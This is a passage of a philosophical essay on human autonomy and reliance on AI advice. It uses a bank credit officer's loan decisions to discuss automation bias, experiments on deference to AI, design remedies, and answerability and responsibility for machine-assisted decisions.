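Practical authority is even harder to attribute to a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enoch thinks that exercising it requires intending to give someone a reason and intending that person to recognise the intention. N. P. Adams thinks that an authority must recognise the responsibility that comes with issuing directives. Stephen Darwall holds that an authority has standing to demand compliance. He objects to Raz that a client may do better by following all her financial adviser's instructions, yet not be accountable to the adviser if she ignores them. The objection is even more convincing when a scoring model replaces the adviser, because an officer who ignores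 a sound score may wrong the bank or an applicant, but she doesn't wrong the software.

Raz could reply that a duty to follow a directive need not be owed to whoever issued it. That would let the model meet the normal justification thesis, but it is simpler to say that any practical authority belongs to the bank. If the bank orders its staff to follow the score, they are obeying the bank, and the model is a tool the bank chose.

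Averaging and double counting do as much damage whether the model is called an instrument or an expert. The label does affect Wolff's complaint, though. He thought that an autonomous person "is not subject to the will of another", and a scoring model has no will. An officer who freely adopts it as a forecasting tool is in that respect less subordinate than one who follows a domineering supervisor. But she loses something she would have if she deferred to an experienced colleague, who has thought about the upholsterer and can tell her what they thought, because with the model perhaps nobody has thought about him.

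### The Delft argument

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) consider that loss serious. They call automation bias weak when a person follows the machine without looking at accessible evidence against its output, and strong when she has looked at the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence. The strong form involves deference, which they argue interferes with the person's agency and with a duty to exercise judgement. They accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system is much better than people at a task they can't check.

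As evidence that strong bias exists, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. In 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation 67 times. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as bias. Counting them this way is questionable, because anyone who sensibly follows a better but fallible judge will sometimes exchange a right answer for a wrong one. The fact that switching made estimates worse more often than better is more suggestive of bias.

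A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues provides better evidence. Players first used another player's record to judge whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought he very probably wouldn't, 6 per cent cooperated with him without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

The argument about agency has three versions. In the first, a radiologist is confident that a lung nodule's spiky edges and the patient's heavy smoking are warning signs, but he discharges the patient because the system classified the nodule as benign. His action contradicts his own judgement, so it isn't self-governed. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument fails if he was unsure and reasonably trusted the system more than himself. The second version covers some of those cases. He can keep trusting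 the system after one error, but if its errors accumulate and his trust never falls, he apparently isn't using his capacity to revise his beliefs. In the third, a person who keeps deferring against the evidence may no longer see herself as a legitimate decision-maker, often because her workplace treats the machine's answer as the standard and makes her justify any departure from it.

The second version is the most useful for the officer because it doesn't treat relying on the model as wrong in itself, and it identifies a mistake she could make. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy. He knows that the model's data contain too few such people, but he defers to the model because it has generally worked well for him. He lets this general reason override a specific reason to distrust the model in this case,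 so Raz would have no cause to defend him.

In their argument about duty, Jovchevski and colleagues hold that when a decision gravely affects someone's life, the purpose of keeping a person involved is for her to exercise moral judgement about it. She must be able to justify her decision with reasons that bear on the case. If she says that the evidence pointed the other way but the system is usually right, she is giving a reason about the system instead. Jovchevski and colleagues even suggest that a harmful error is more troubling when a person makes it by deferring to a machine than when the machine makes it alone.

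This is persuasive when she has ignored good evidence, but much less so when she has none. If a superior system detects something a doctor can't see, the patient would presumably want the doctor to follow the system. The doctor would do so because it gives the patient the best chance, and that reason is about the patient as well as the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues allow people to follow the output if they reflect critically on the action they endorse. It is still disputed whether people must reflect on every case or may sometimes reflect once for a whole class of cases.

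### Knowing when to stop

Wolff's followers should concede that deciding, on evidence, to rely on another's judgement can be as autonomous as any other decision. Wolff's shipwrecked passenger does something similar when she takes account of the captain's orders without regarding them as binding. The officer who tested the model on old files gathered knowledge and predicted outcomes, which Wolff said taking responsibility involves, but she did so for a class of applicants at once.

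Following a better judge may be justified even for someone who never reflects on it, because it reliably connects her actions with good reasons. But if Raz's defenders rely on this justification, they give up the claim that she is autonomous. To keep that claim, they must concede that she has to be able to recognise when the machine has stopped being the better judge. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani uses that condition to criticise the service conception in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

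The condition is hard to meet in lending, because nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The officer could follow the model for years without noticing that it wrongly refused every upholsterer in the county. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, though it would probably lose some money on defaults. Long reliance on the model may also weaken the judgement she would need to notice a problem in the files.

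For that reason she might do better to decide in advance when to stop relying on the model. Suppose five in every 100 approved loans default when the model is working properly. If defaults are independent of one another, ten or more in 100 would occur by luck only about 3 per cent of the time. She could commit now to going back to judging every file herself if she sees ten defaults in 100 loans, and ask a colleague to keep the count.

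## Whether people reflect on machine advice, and what makes them do so

An officer who decides in advance when she will stop trusting the model has examined her own reliance on it, as theories of reflective endorsement require. Experimenters can't easily observe whether people examine their reliance, so they usually knowingly give people wrong advice and see who notices.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

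In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, the strategic use of a tool such as a calculator as part of one's own reasoning. Surrender is also narrower than deference, because a person can defer after careful thought.

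One study used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale each time.

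Participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, while those with the assistant solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. People with the assistant were also more confident than those working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), and getting more wrong answers did not significantly reduce their confidence.

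Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants gave the assistant's answer in 73 per cent of consultations that produced wrong advice, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. This probably overstates the assistant's influence, since the wrong answer was also the one that people tend to reach unaided. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall. If it affected only the half of cases in which people consulted the assistant, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points in those cases. Most of the people who followed wrong advice would therefore have been wrong anyway. The count also combines people who copied the answer with people who thought about it and found it convincing.

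The assistant helped slightly on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. At the rates in the first experiment, it would raise accuracy if it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did not consult the assistant more often than people with unlimited time (50 against 54 per cent of puzzles), and they followed its wrong advice at about the same rate. But they were much worse at finding the right answer themselves. When the assistant gave wrong advice, they corrected it only 6 per cent of the time, compared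 with 20 per cent across all the experiments. A credit officer with ninety seconds per file might similarly doubt a refusal but not have time to check it.

According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the theory behind these experiments treats AI as a third mode of thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. The results would also fit the simpler view that people take advice from a source that sounds confident.

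### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Instead of deciding the upholsterer's case herself, the officer could ask him for more documents or pass his file to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether advice makes people less willing to withhold judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any question. People seldom describe such details online, so the language model that supplied the advice was almost always wrong.

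In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined to answer 1 per cent, compared with 35 per cent without it. Another experiment also measured confidence. With AI, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

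Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if the answer was more likely than not to be right. People without AI were right 33 per cent of the time and people with it 17 per cent, so both groups would have done better to decline every question. People without AI declined 21 per cent of questions, and people with it declined 2 per cent. In a later experiment, participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, and these figures rose to 41 and 8 per cent.

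Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. But the participants had not chosen the questions and had little way of knowing that the tool was bad at them. Several newer models that the researchers tried all failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to those models might reasonably expect help. The experiments are better evidence that people treat an available answer as a sufficient basis for deciding. If so, officers might stop referring difficult files to colleagues once every file arrives with a recommendation, even if the bank still allows referrals.

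### Less effort without more deference

People can also think less without following the machine more. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated the accuracy of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. A fact-checker could therefore skim the evidence because of the AI's high confidence, and then trust her own hasty impression over its prediction. This differs from surrender, perhaps because a chatbot supplies a finished answer with reasons, while a person given only a prediction still has to reach a verdict.

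The form of the help may also affect how well people detect errors later. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. Spatola's 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. A bank that gave its officers direct answers would immediately see them work faster, but might not discover that they had become less vigilant until the model failed.

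### Choosing an adviser who argues the other side

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) complicates the impression these results might give that people just want to be told what to do. In the study, 121 people chose between AI advisers. After completing a questionnaire about their values, they read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation, with replies from three advisers.

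For a person who cares more about others than about achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party to show care for the friend. Another also recommended going, but to strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself. When participants chose whom they would ask about a similar decision, 40 per cent of choices went to the adviser who shared their values but recommended the other option, 31 per cent to the one who matched both their values and their decision, and 29 per cent to the one who matched only their decision.

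Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives grounded in what they care about. The preference is modest, since random choice would have given each adviser 33 per cent. Participants may instead have found a contrary view more interesting, since only one of the three advisers recommended the less favoured option. A fourth adviser who recommended that option for reasons the participant didn't share would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers had written such replies but did not include them in the choice.

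The preference faded when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about who should draft a message, and 38 per cent about who should act for them. People who more strongly preferred one value over its rival were more likely to turn down all three for consulting and drafting. The study measured which advisers people chose, not whether they followed the advice or reconsidered a decision. It gives some reason to think that officers would accept a system that argues against their first inclination, but doesn't show that they would decide better with it.

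### Money and feedback

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave tested the remedy with the clearest measured benefit. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | Control group | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
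| Puzzles solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice overridden, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice overridden, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The rewarded group overrode the assistant more often and was better at picking out wrong advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, about 84 per cent of its overrides would have rejected wrong advice, compared with 62 per cent in the control group. Rewarded participants also did better when the assistant was right, so there was no trade-off in accuracy. But the gap between their results with right and wrong advice narrowed only from 38 points to 36. Their unaided accuracy rose by 22 points, so the improvement may have come more from trying harder at the puzzles in general than from being warier of the assistant.

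The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. In the film experiments, money had smaller effects. With reminders of the stakes, participants sought advice on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 per cent. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the smaller effects suggest that feedback contributed to the improvement. That would be unfortunate for banks, which seldom get prompt feedback on their lending. A bank could mix some closed files, whose outcomes it knows, into the officer's queue and tell her immediately how each one turned out. If one file in 20 were closed, this would take about 5 per cent of her time.

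### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept advice. A system might require people to give their own answer first, wait for the advice, or work through a checklist. Answering first helps because it gives people something to compare with the advice. If the officer has already written "approve" when the system recommends refusal, she has to resolve the disagreement, but if she sees the recommendation first, she may never form her own view.

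Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes the best-known early test, in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave some of them forcing designs and others explanations. The forcing designs led to better performance when a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, but participants disliked them.

de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reviews this and later work. The benefit was greatest among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. In the puzzle experiments, those people already did better than others when the assistant was wrong. Cognitive forcing may therefore do most for the people who need it least.

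A forcing design also takes time. If an officer spends four minutes on a file and writing a verdict first adds a minute, she will get through 80 files in the time that 100 used to take. The design could also reduce accuracy by making her reject more good advice. Suppose the machine is right about 900 loans in 1,000. If the design led her to correct 20 more of the machine's 100 errors but also to reject another 27 (3 per cent) of its 900 sound recommendations, the bank would end up with seven fewer correct decisions.

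### Partial explanations and questions

Explanations often fail to make advice easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues accounted for earlier failures of explanations. People could do easy tasks themselves as easily as they could check the explanation, and on hard tasks the explanation was often as difficult to understand as the task, so checking it saved no effort.

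A partial explanation gives the person some of the reasoning and leaves her to finish it. The officer's screen might show the months when the upholsterer's customers pay and the dates when repayments fall due, without saying whether the two fit. In a 2025 study that de Jong describes, people engaged with this kind of design when they felt able to work out the answer on their own, but otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This is a serious weakness, because a person who can't work out the answer will also find it hard to notice when the suggestion is wrong.

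Pim Haselager and colleagues have proposed "reflection machines", which question a person about her decision instead of supplying one. Such a system might ask the officer what evidence would lead her to approve the upholsterer's loan, or whether she would refuse a salaried applicant with the same balance. To answer, she has to state a reason she might otherwise have left vague, and she may find she doesn't believe it.

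*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests similar prompts in AI-assisted writing, where participants work with an AI-generated plan and draft. One prompt concerns the plan's assumptions and another consists of "what if" questions. Neither has a correct answer, since the aim is to encourage reflection. That makes such prompts suitable for questions of value, but also easy to answer without thinking, since an officer in a hurry could type "cash flow" every time.

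### Warnings that the advice may fail

Philosophers use the word "defeater" for information that removes a person's justification for a belief. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, as the upholsterer's bank statements might be. Others show only that the grounds for the belief are unreliable. For example, a notice that the model was trained on few applicants with irregular income gives the officer a reason to stop relying on the score, even though it isn't evidence about whether this applicant will repay. A tool that breaks also gives its user a reason to stop relying on it, but machine advice usually doesn't unless it comes with a warning of this kind.

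A warning that appears only on doubtful cases takes much less time than questions on every file. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the bank can put a warning on 100 files that contain 60 of those errors. The officer then knows that 60 per cent of the recommendations with warnings are wrong, so they deserve most of her attention. Only about 4 per cent of the other 900 are wrong, which gives her less reason to look for errors there, but they still contain 40. The fact-checking experiment suggests that she will put even less effort into these files if they also carry confident predictions.

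The experiments above did not test such warnings, so the case for them here rests more on argument than on evidence. Their value would also depend on whether the bank can tell which cases are doubtful. It could check for unfamiliar applicants fairly easily, but that check would give no warning if the model had learned a false pattern from thousands of familiar ones.

### Whether the effects last

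de Jong points out that most research on these remedies covers single sessions, which can't show what happens after months of use. People may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated security warnings. A person who reflects only when a system tells her to may also fail to develop the habit herself. If the bank then removed the prompts, she would have neither the support nor the skill.

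The few longer studies mostly examine trust and reliance, not whether people can still reason unaided. One exception is a study of chess players, whose improvement depended on how they chose to use AI feedback. In medicine, Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosing without it, a decline that good results with AI can hide.

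A new officer may learn more if the software withholds its advice for a while, but a colleague with twenty years' experience may find the delay tedious and slightly insulting. The software could assess each officer's competence and adapt to it. de Jong objects that this would give officers less say over their own development, so a remedy meant to protect professional judgement could end up restricting it. Employers may soon drop these remedies if they measure staff by speed and competitors sell the same advice without interruptions.

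### What managers say they do

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis asked managers ten open questions about AI and their own autonomy, and sorted the answers into the four phases of framing, evaluating, committing and enacting. The managers described reflection as part of how their firms work.

Managers said they protected the framing phase by controlling what the AI receives. Some withheld certain areas of the firm's knowledge from it, and others simulated failures or insisted that a person be able to stop it. To evaluate its output, they compared it with past results and expert judgement, and ruled some questions off limits. In the evaluation phase, the study also includes "why-not logs", where managers record why they resisted or reinterpreted a suggestion, and templates for justifying overrides.

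Before committing to a decision, some participants held sessions to analyze the AI's rationale or rehearsed the decision to see where it might lead. One said they sometimes ignored suggestions that weren't wrong but didn't fit the firm. Another described autonomy as "less about rejecting AI output and more about understanding why you agree". This view is close to reflexivity, and it suits co-decisions well because people so often agree with the AI when making them.

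In the enacting phase, firms let AI act alone only within set limits and audited the results. They also used maps of non-delegable decisions, which list the decisions a person must make. What firms learn can then change the next round of framing. For example, if a team overrides a recommendation because it seems unfair, the reason can become a label in the data and a rule for the system. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis call this cycle the Human–AI autonomy loop. Their own recommendations include keeping AI out of early discussions and having a second team interpret the same output independently.

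It is hard to know how much of this happens. The researchers describe their data as in-depth interviews, but the managers filled in an emailed questionnaire, and only about one in ten of those invited gave usable answers. The researchers discussed the results in focus groups with five academics and five managers, but did not observe any decisions or measure whether the practices changed them. They acknowledge that retrospective accounts can't capture how autonomy shifts from moment to moment.

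The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the number of themes as 23, 17 and 18 in different places. It reports 1,262 coded statements, but says that 149 quotations on one theme make up 9.95 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 1,500. Two coders agreed fairly well on a sample of the answers, so the descriptions of individual practices may be sound, but the percentages are a poor guide to how common each practice is.

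### How managers can be in charge and still defer

The managers say that they question AI and make the important decisions themselves, while people in experiments accept most of its wrong answers. This may be partly because senior managers choosing a strategy know more and have more at stake than people solving puzzles for a few cents. The managers may also have more time, as well as colleagues to argue with.

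A manager who says "AI advises, we decide" is describing who has authority, whereas an experiment measures what people do with particular answers. The manager may be right even if she nearly always follows the advice. A firm's directors could make every major decision themselves, as its map of non-delegable decisions requires, and still take most of their conclusions from the same summary.

A person can also remember her disagreements accurately and still overestimate her independence. Suppose the credit officer receives 1,000 recommendations in a year, of which 100 are wrong, and responds as people did in the first puzzle experiment. She would override about 20 of the wrong recommendations and 66 of the right ones. That is more than one override a week, and each might involve real thought. She could truthfully tell a researcher that she often challenges the machine, even though she followed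 about 80 of its 100 errors.

A why-not log would support her account, because it would contain all 86 overrides and none of the 80 errors she accepted. The bank would learn more if it also asked her why she agreed in a random sample of files.

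## Moral accountability: autonomy as answering for a decision

Some philosophers think that a person governs a decision only if she is prepared to answer for it when somebody challenges her. If the bank asked its credit officer why she had agreed with the machine about the upholsterer, it would learn something about her reasoning, but these philosophers think her readiness to answer matters more than what the bank would learn.

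### The wholly deferential person

This view grew partly out of a problem with reflective endorsement. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form her own interests and values, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Andrea Westlund noticed that this woman seems to embrace her role without ambivalence, so Frankfurt's theory counts her as autonomous.

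Westlund thinks the answer depends on how deep the deference goes. Suppose a friend asks the wife why she is giving up her own life to move. She might reply that a wife should put her husband's career first. The friend may find this a terrible reason, but the wife has treated the question as hers to answer and has answered it. If her deference is deep, she hears every challenge as meant for her husband, with herself as the messenger. According to Westlund's *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), a deeply deferential person may be quite able to examine objections and construct arguments but doesn't expect it of herself.

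For Westlund, autonomy requires a disposition to hold oneself answerable to other people's criticism of the commitments one acts on. This includes accepting that one may be unable to defend some of those commitments. Most people hold some values that nobody has ever questioned, and they can still be answerable for them if they would take a challenge seriously. Too little confidence threatens autonomy, but so does too much, because someone who can't imagine being wrong isn't open to criticism, however many arguments she has ready.

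When the upholsterer telephones to ask why the bank refused him, the officer might say, "You'd have to ask the system." This is honest if she had no power to approve the loan. If she did, she sounds much like the deeply deferential wife, passing on a question that was meant for her. An officer can still defer to the model and pass Westlund's test. If she follows the model as a policy, and would defend or reconsider that policy if the upholsterer objected, she holds herself answerable.

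John Christman suggested that Westlund had described only a skill, the ability to sift through one's reasons, which some people could exercise well alone. Westlund answers that the deferential person may already have this skill, but that she lacks a sense of owing anyone a response. If Westlund is right, a bank could train its officers in critical thinking and make them much better at evaluating loans without making any of them feel responsible for answering the upholsterer's question.

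### Authority to speak for oneself

According to Pisani (2024), in *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*, Paul Benson starts from the similar idea that people make their actions their own by claiming the authority to speak for them when they might be criticized. They usually claim this authority implicitly, by treating themselves as having it. A person must therefore see herself as competent to answer and worthy of answering. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, treats these attitudes as preconditions of holding oneself answerable, though someone can have them without being fully answerable.

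One of Benson's examples is an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a mental disorder. She trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, and gradually comes to think of herself as incompetent. She can reason as well as before, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for what she does. A bank could do something similar to its staff without malice. Suppose it tells them at every training session that human lenders are biased and inconsistent, and that the model has passed tests on half a million loans. All of this might be true, but an officer who concluded that she was unfit to form a view about the upholsterer would have lost something Benson thinks she needs for autonomy, even if she could still read accounts as well as before.

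Pisani objects that Benson's account makes autonomy both reactive and retroactive. It is reactive because a person who never faces criticism never makes her actions her own, and a mere disposition to respond doesn't seem to make them her own either. Westlund can reply that someone who is answerable but unchallenged differs from someone who isn't answerable at all, since only the first would rethink her values if she met a good objection.

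The charge that Benson's account works retroactively is more damaging. Pisani imagines someone who gives in to pressure from a religious leader and later defends what he did. On Benson's account, the defence makes the act his own after the fact. Similarly, the credit officer might sign a refusal unread to clear her queue, then open the file when the upholsterer complains a month later and find an excellent reason for the refusal. She may now be willing to defend it, but it would be odd to say that she governed it when she signed. It seems better to say that she now faces a second decision, whether to let the refusal stand, and that she can govern that one. If she recorded her reasons when she signed, that would help the bank tell the two decisions apart.

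Pisani adds that a person who is generally open to criticism can still make a particular choice under pressure. This is a problem only for the view that answerability is sufficient for autonomy, and Westlund claims only that it is necessary. The chapter *Answerability* argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. For example, an officer who willingly explains the bank's refusals to angry applicants may still have had no power to approve anyone.

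### What it means to be responsible

When the bank says that its officer is responsible for the refusal, it could mean several things. Gary Watson distinguished two of them in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996). An action is attributable to a person if it expresses her own values and ends. She is accountable for it if others may fairly make demands of her and treat her worse for failing to meet them. Watson thought accountability required a fair opportunity to avoid the failure. David Shoemaker later argued for a third kind, answerability, which concerns a person's judgement about reasons. Someone might keep loving a person despite seeing no reason to. The love reveals a good deal about her and is attributable to her, but she has no judgement to offer if asked why.

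Suppose the officer's heart sinks whenever she opens a file from a self-employed applicant, although she thinks the reaction is groundless. The reaction may be attributable to her, but it doesn't rest on a judgement she could defend. If she refuses the upholsterer because she judges his income too irregular, she is answerable for the refusal. She is also morally accountable if she had the time, the evidence and the power to decide otherwise, because he can then fairly resent a careless refusal and ask her to put it right.

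Liability can exist without any of this. If the bank deducts defaults from her bonus, she loses money when a florist goes bankrupt after a flood nobody could have foreseen. Conversely, the bank might pay the whole cost of her careless refusal, for which the upholsterer rightly blames her.

Devitt (2022) sets out conditions for blame in military decisions that transfer easily to a bank. To be blamed, a person must understand her situation, be able to intervene, and control her own decision. She isn't to blame for acting on poor or partial information unless she kept herself uninformed. A bank officer has a good excuse if she couldn't have known that the model's data contained hardly any sole traders, but a much weaker one if the bank sent her a two-page summary of the model's limits and she deleted it.

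A person can also be autonomous without being morally accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that self-government doesn't require a grasp of right and wrong, so someone might do wrong autonomously and not be to blame. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up to share his father's values completely. JoJo does what he wants and wants to have those desires, but Wolf doubts that anyone with his childhood could have learned better, and thinks he is not morally responsible. Critics of her view say that his upbringing might excuse him without showing that his acts aren't his own.

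If they are right, deserving blame can't be part of what autonomy is. Readiness to answer is a more plausible requirement, since even JoJo might give his reasons enthusiastically if asked. Rubel and colleagues make a related but looser connection, listing moral responsibility for one's actions among the things a person takes on when she successfully governs herself.

### Answering for a recommendation she cannot explain

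Answerability seems to support a quick argument against relying on AI. A person who governs a decision must be able to give her own reasons for it. A model that prints only a score supplies no reasons. So anyone who relies on such a model doesn't govern her decision.

The argument leaves out the reasons a person can have for relying on something she can't explain. The officer who refuses a teacher on the model's advice can cite her own test of the model on salaried applicants. That reason is hers, since she did the testing and drew the conclusion. A defender of the argument would have to require reasons about the particular applicant, as Jovchevski and colleagues do for decisions that gravely affect someone's life.

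The officer cannot give the upholsterer the same answer. Her test covered people with salaries, so she doesn't know enough to tell him that the model is reliable and that she has checked its limits. The quick argument reaches the right result about him, but for the wrong reason. She has no evidence about how reliable the model is for people like him, and she would still have none if it printed a full page of explanation.

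Suppose she now tests the model on self-employed applicants and finds that its forecasts are sound. It gives the upholsterer a 20 per cent chance of default. "The system is reliable" would still be a poor answer, because he would probably take it to mean that he wouldn't have repaid, whereas the forecast implies that about four in five applicants like him would. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* observes that a bank may set up a system to rule out risky borrowers even though it also rules out some low-risk ones. If the bank earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £9,000 on each default, five loans like the upholsterer's would lose it £5,000 on average. The officer could tell him, "Most people in your position repay, but the one in five who doesn't costs us more than the other four bring in." This answer is better than an appeal to reliability, but it also commits her to more, because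 she can sincerely give it as her own reason only if she accepts the bank's policy.

The upholsterer may still want to know which facts about him produced the score, so that he can correct a mistake or apply again in a year. If the model is opaque, she can't tell him. The record of her test would satisfy the bank's auditor, who wants to know why she relies on the model. Good evidence that the model is reliable also gives the upholsterer some assurance that the bank didn't refuse him on a whim, but it doesn't tell him what he could do about the refusal.

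On Westlund's account, her autonomy depends on whether she stays open to his challenge. It can't depend on satisfying him, or an unreasonable applicant could take it away by refusing to be satisfied. Suppose he mentions his contract with the hotel. If she repeats that the model is reliable, she is using its record as a reason not to listen. If she checks whether the model took contracts into account, she is answering for her reliance on it, even if she refuses him again.

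Benson points out that a theory like this needs a standard for which challenges are legitimate. Westlund accepts that people don't owe reasons to everyone who asks, and thinks the standard is itself open to argument. A rival upholsterer has no claim to hear about the file. The applicant plainly has some claim, though he and the bank may disagree about how much he is entitled to know.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

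Susienka argues that judges, doctors and citizens have obligations to particular people that they can't meet by letting AI decide, even if it would reach the same conclusions as human experts. In her view, someone facing life in prison, or the loss of insurance cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for him and who tells him the result. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and regards it as a form of recognition respect, the respect that people owe one another simply as persons.

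Her second argument concerns the person who hands the decision over. People exercise their moral capacities by taking effective responsibility for others, and if they keep outsourcing hard decisions, they lose some of their moral agency and the dignity that goes with it. This is the argument that bears on the officer's own autonomy. The first is about what the officer owes other people, and she might owe them a human decision even if making it did not benefit her.

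Susienka claims that something is lost when a machine makes a decision, even if the machine is right. A natural objection is that a seriously ill patient would rather have a correct diagnosis from a machine than a wrong one from a doctor who felt the full weight of the decision. Her claim is compatible with that preference, but it is harder to say how much accuracy should be given up to avoid the loss. She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave the limits of that right to public debate.

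In a co-decision, a doctor can follow a scan-reading system because it gives her patient the best chance, and still think about what the result will mean for him and tell him herself. This seems to satisfy much of what Susienka asks for. But a judge who spends thirty seconds copying a recommended sentence doesn't bear the weight of it merely because he signed the order.

The argument applies less clearly to lending, because a bank's relationship with its applicants is less close than a doctor's with her patients, and being refused a van loan is less serious than being sent to prison. But if the refusal would end the upholsterer's business, he might reasonably want somebody at the bank to have understood that before refusing him.

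### Responsibility gaps

Susienka is concerned with decisions that may be correct. A separate debate is about who is responsible when a machine gets something wrong. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. We ordinarily hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they can control and predict it. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. He concluded that a society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face cases in which its usual ways of assigning responsibility fail.

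Suppose the bank's model retrains itself every month and, after a bad winter for builders, starts to refuse all manual workers. Nobody chose this change, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. Someone may still be responsible, because someone decided to let the model retrain without checking what it had learned, and the general risk of such changes was foreseeable.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" of systems, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's results can be traced to at least one person in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her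 responsible for its effects.

The bank's model fails the tracking condition when it misses the hotel contract, since the bank wants to lend to people who can repay and the contract shows that the upholsterer probably can. The tracing condition fails if the credit officer accepts responsibility but doesn't understand the model, while the data scientist understands it but thinks whoever signs is responsible. A bank could fix this by making the data scientist formally responsible for the model's effects. The system might then be under meaningful human control even if the officer governs none of the decisions she signs, because the results can be traced to someone else.

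### The moral crumple zone

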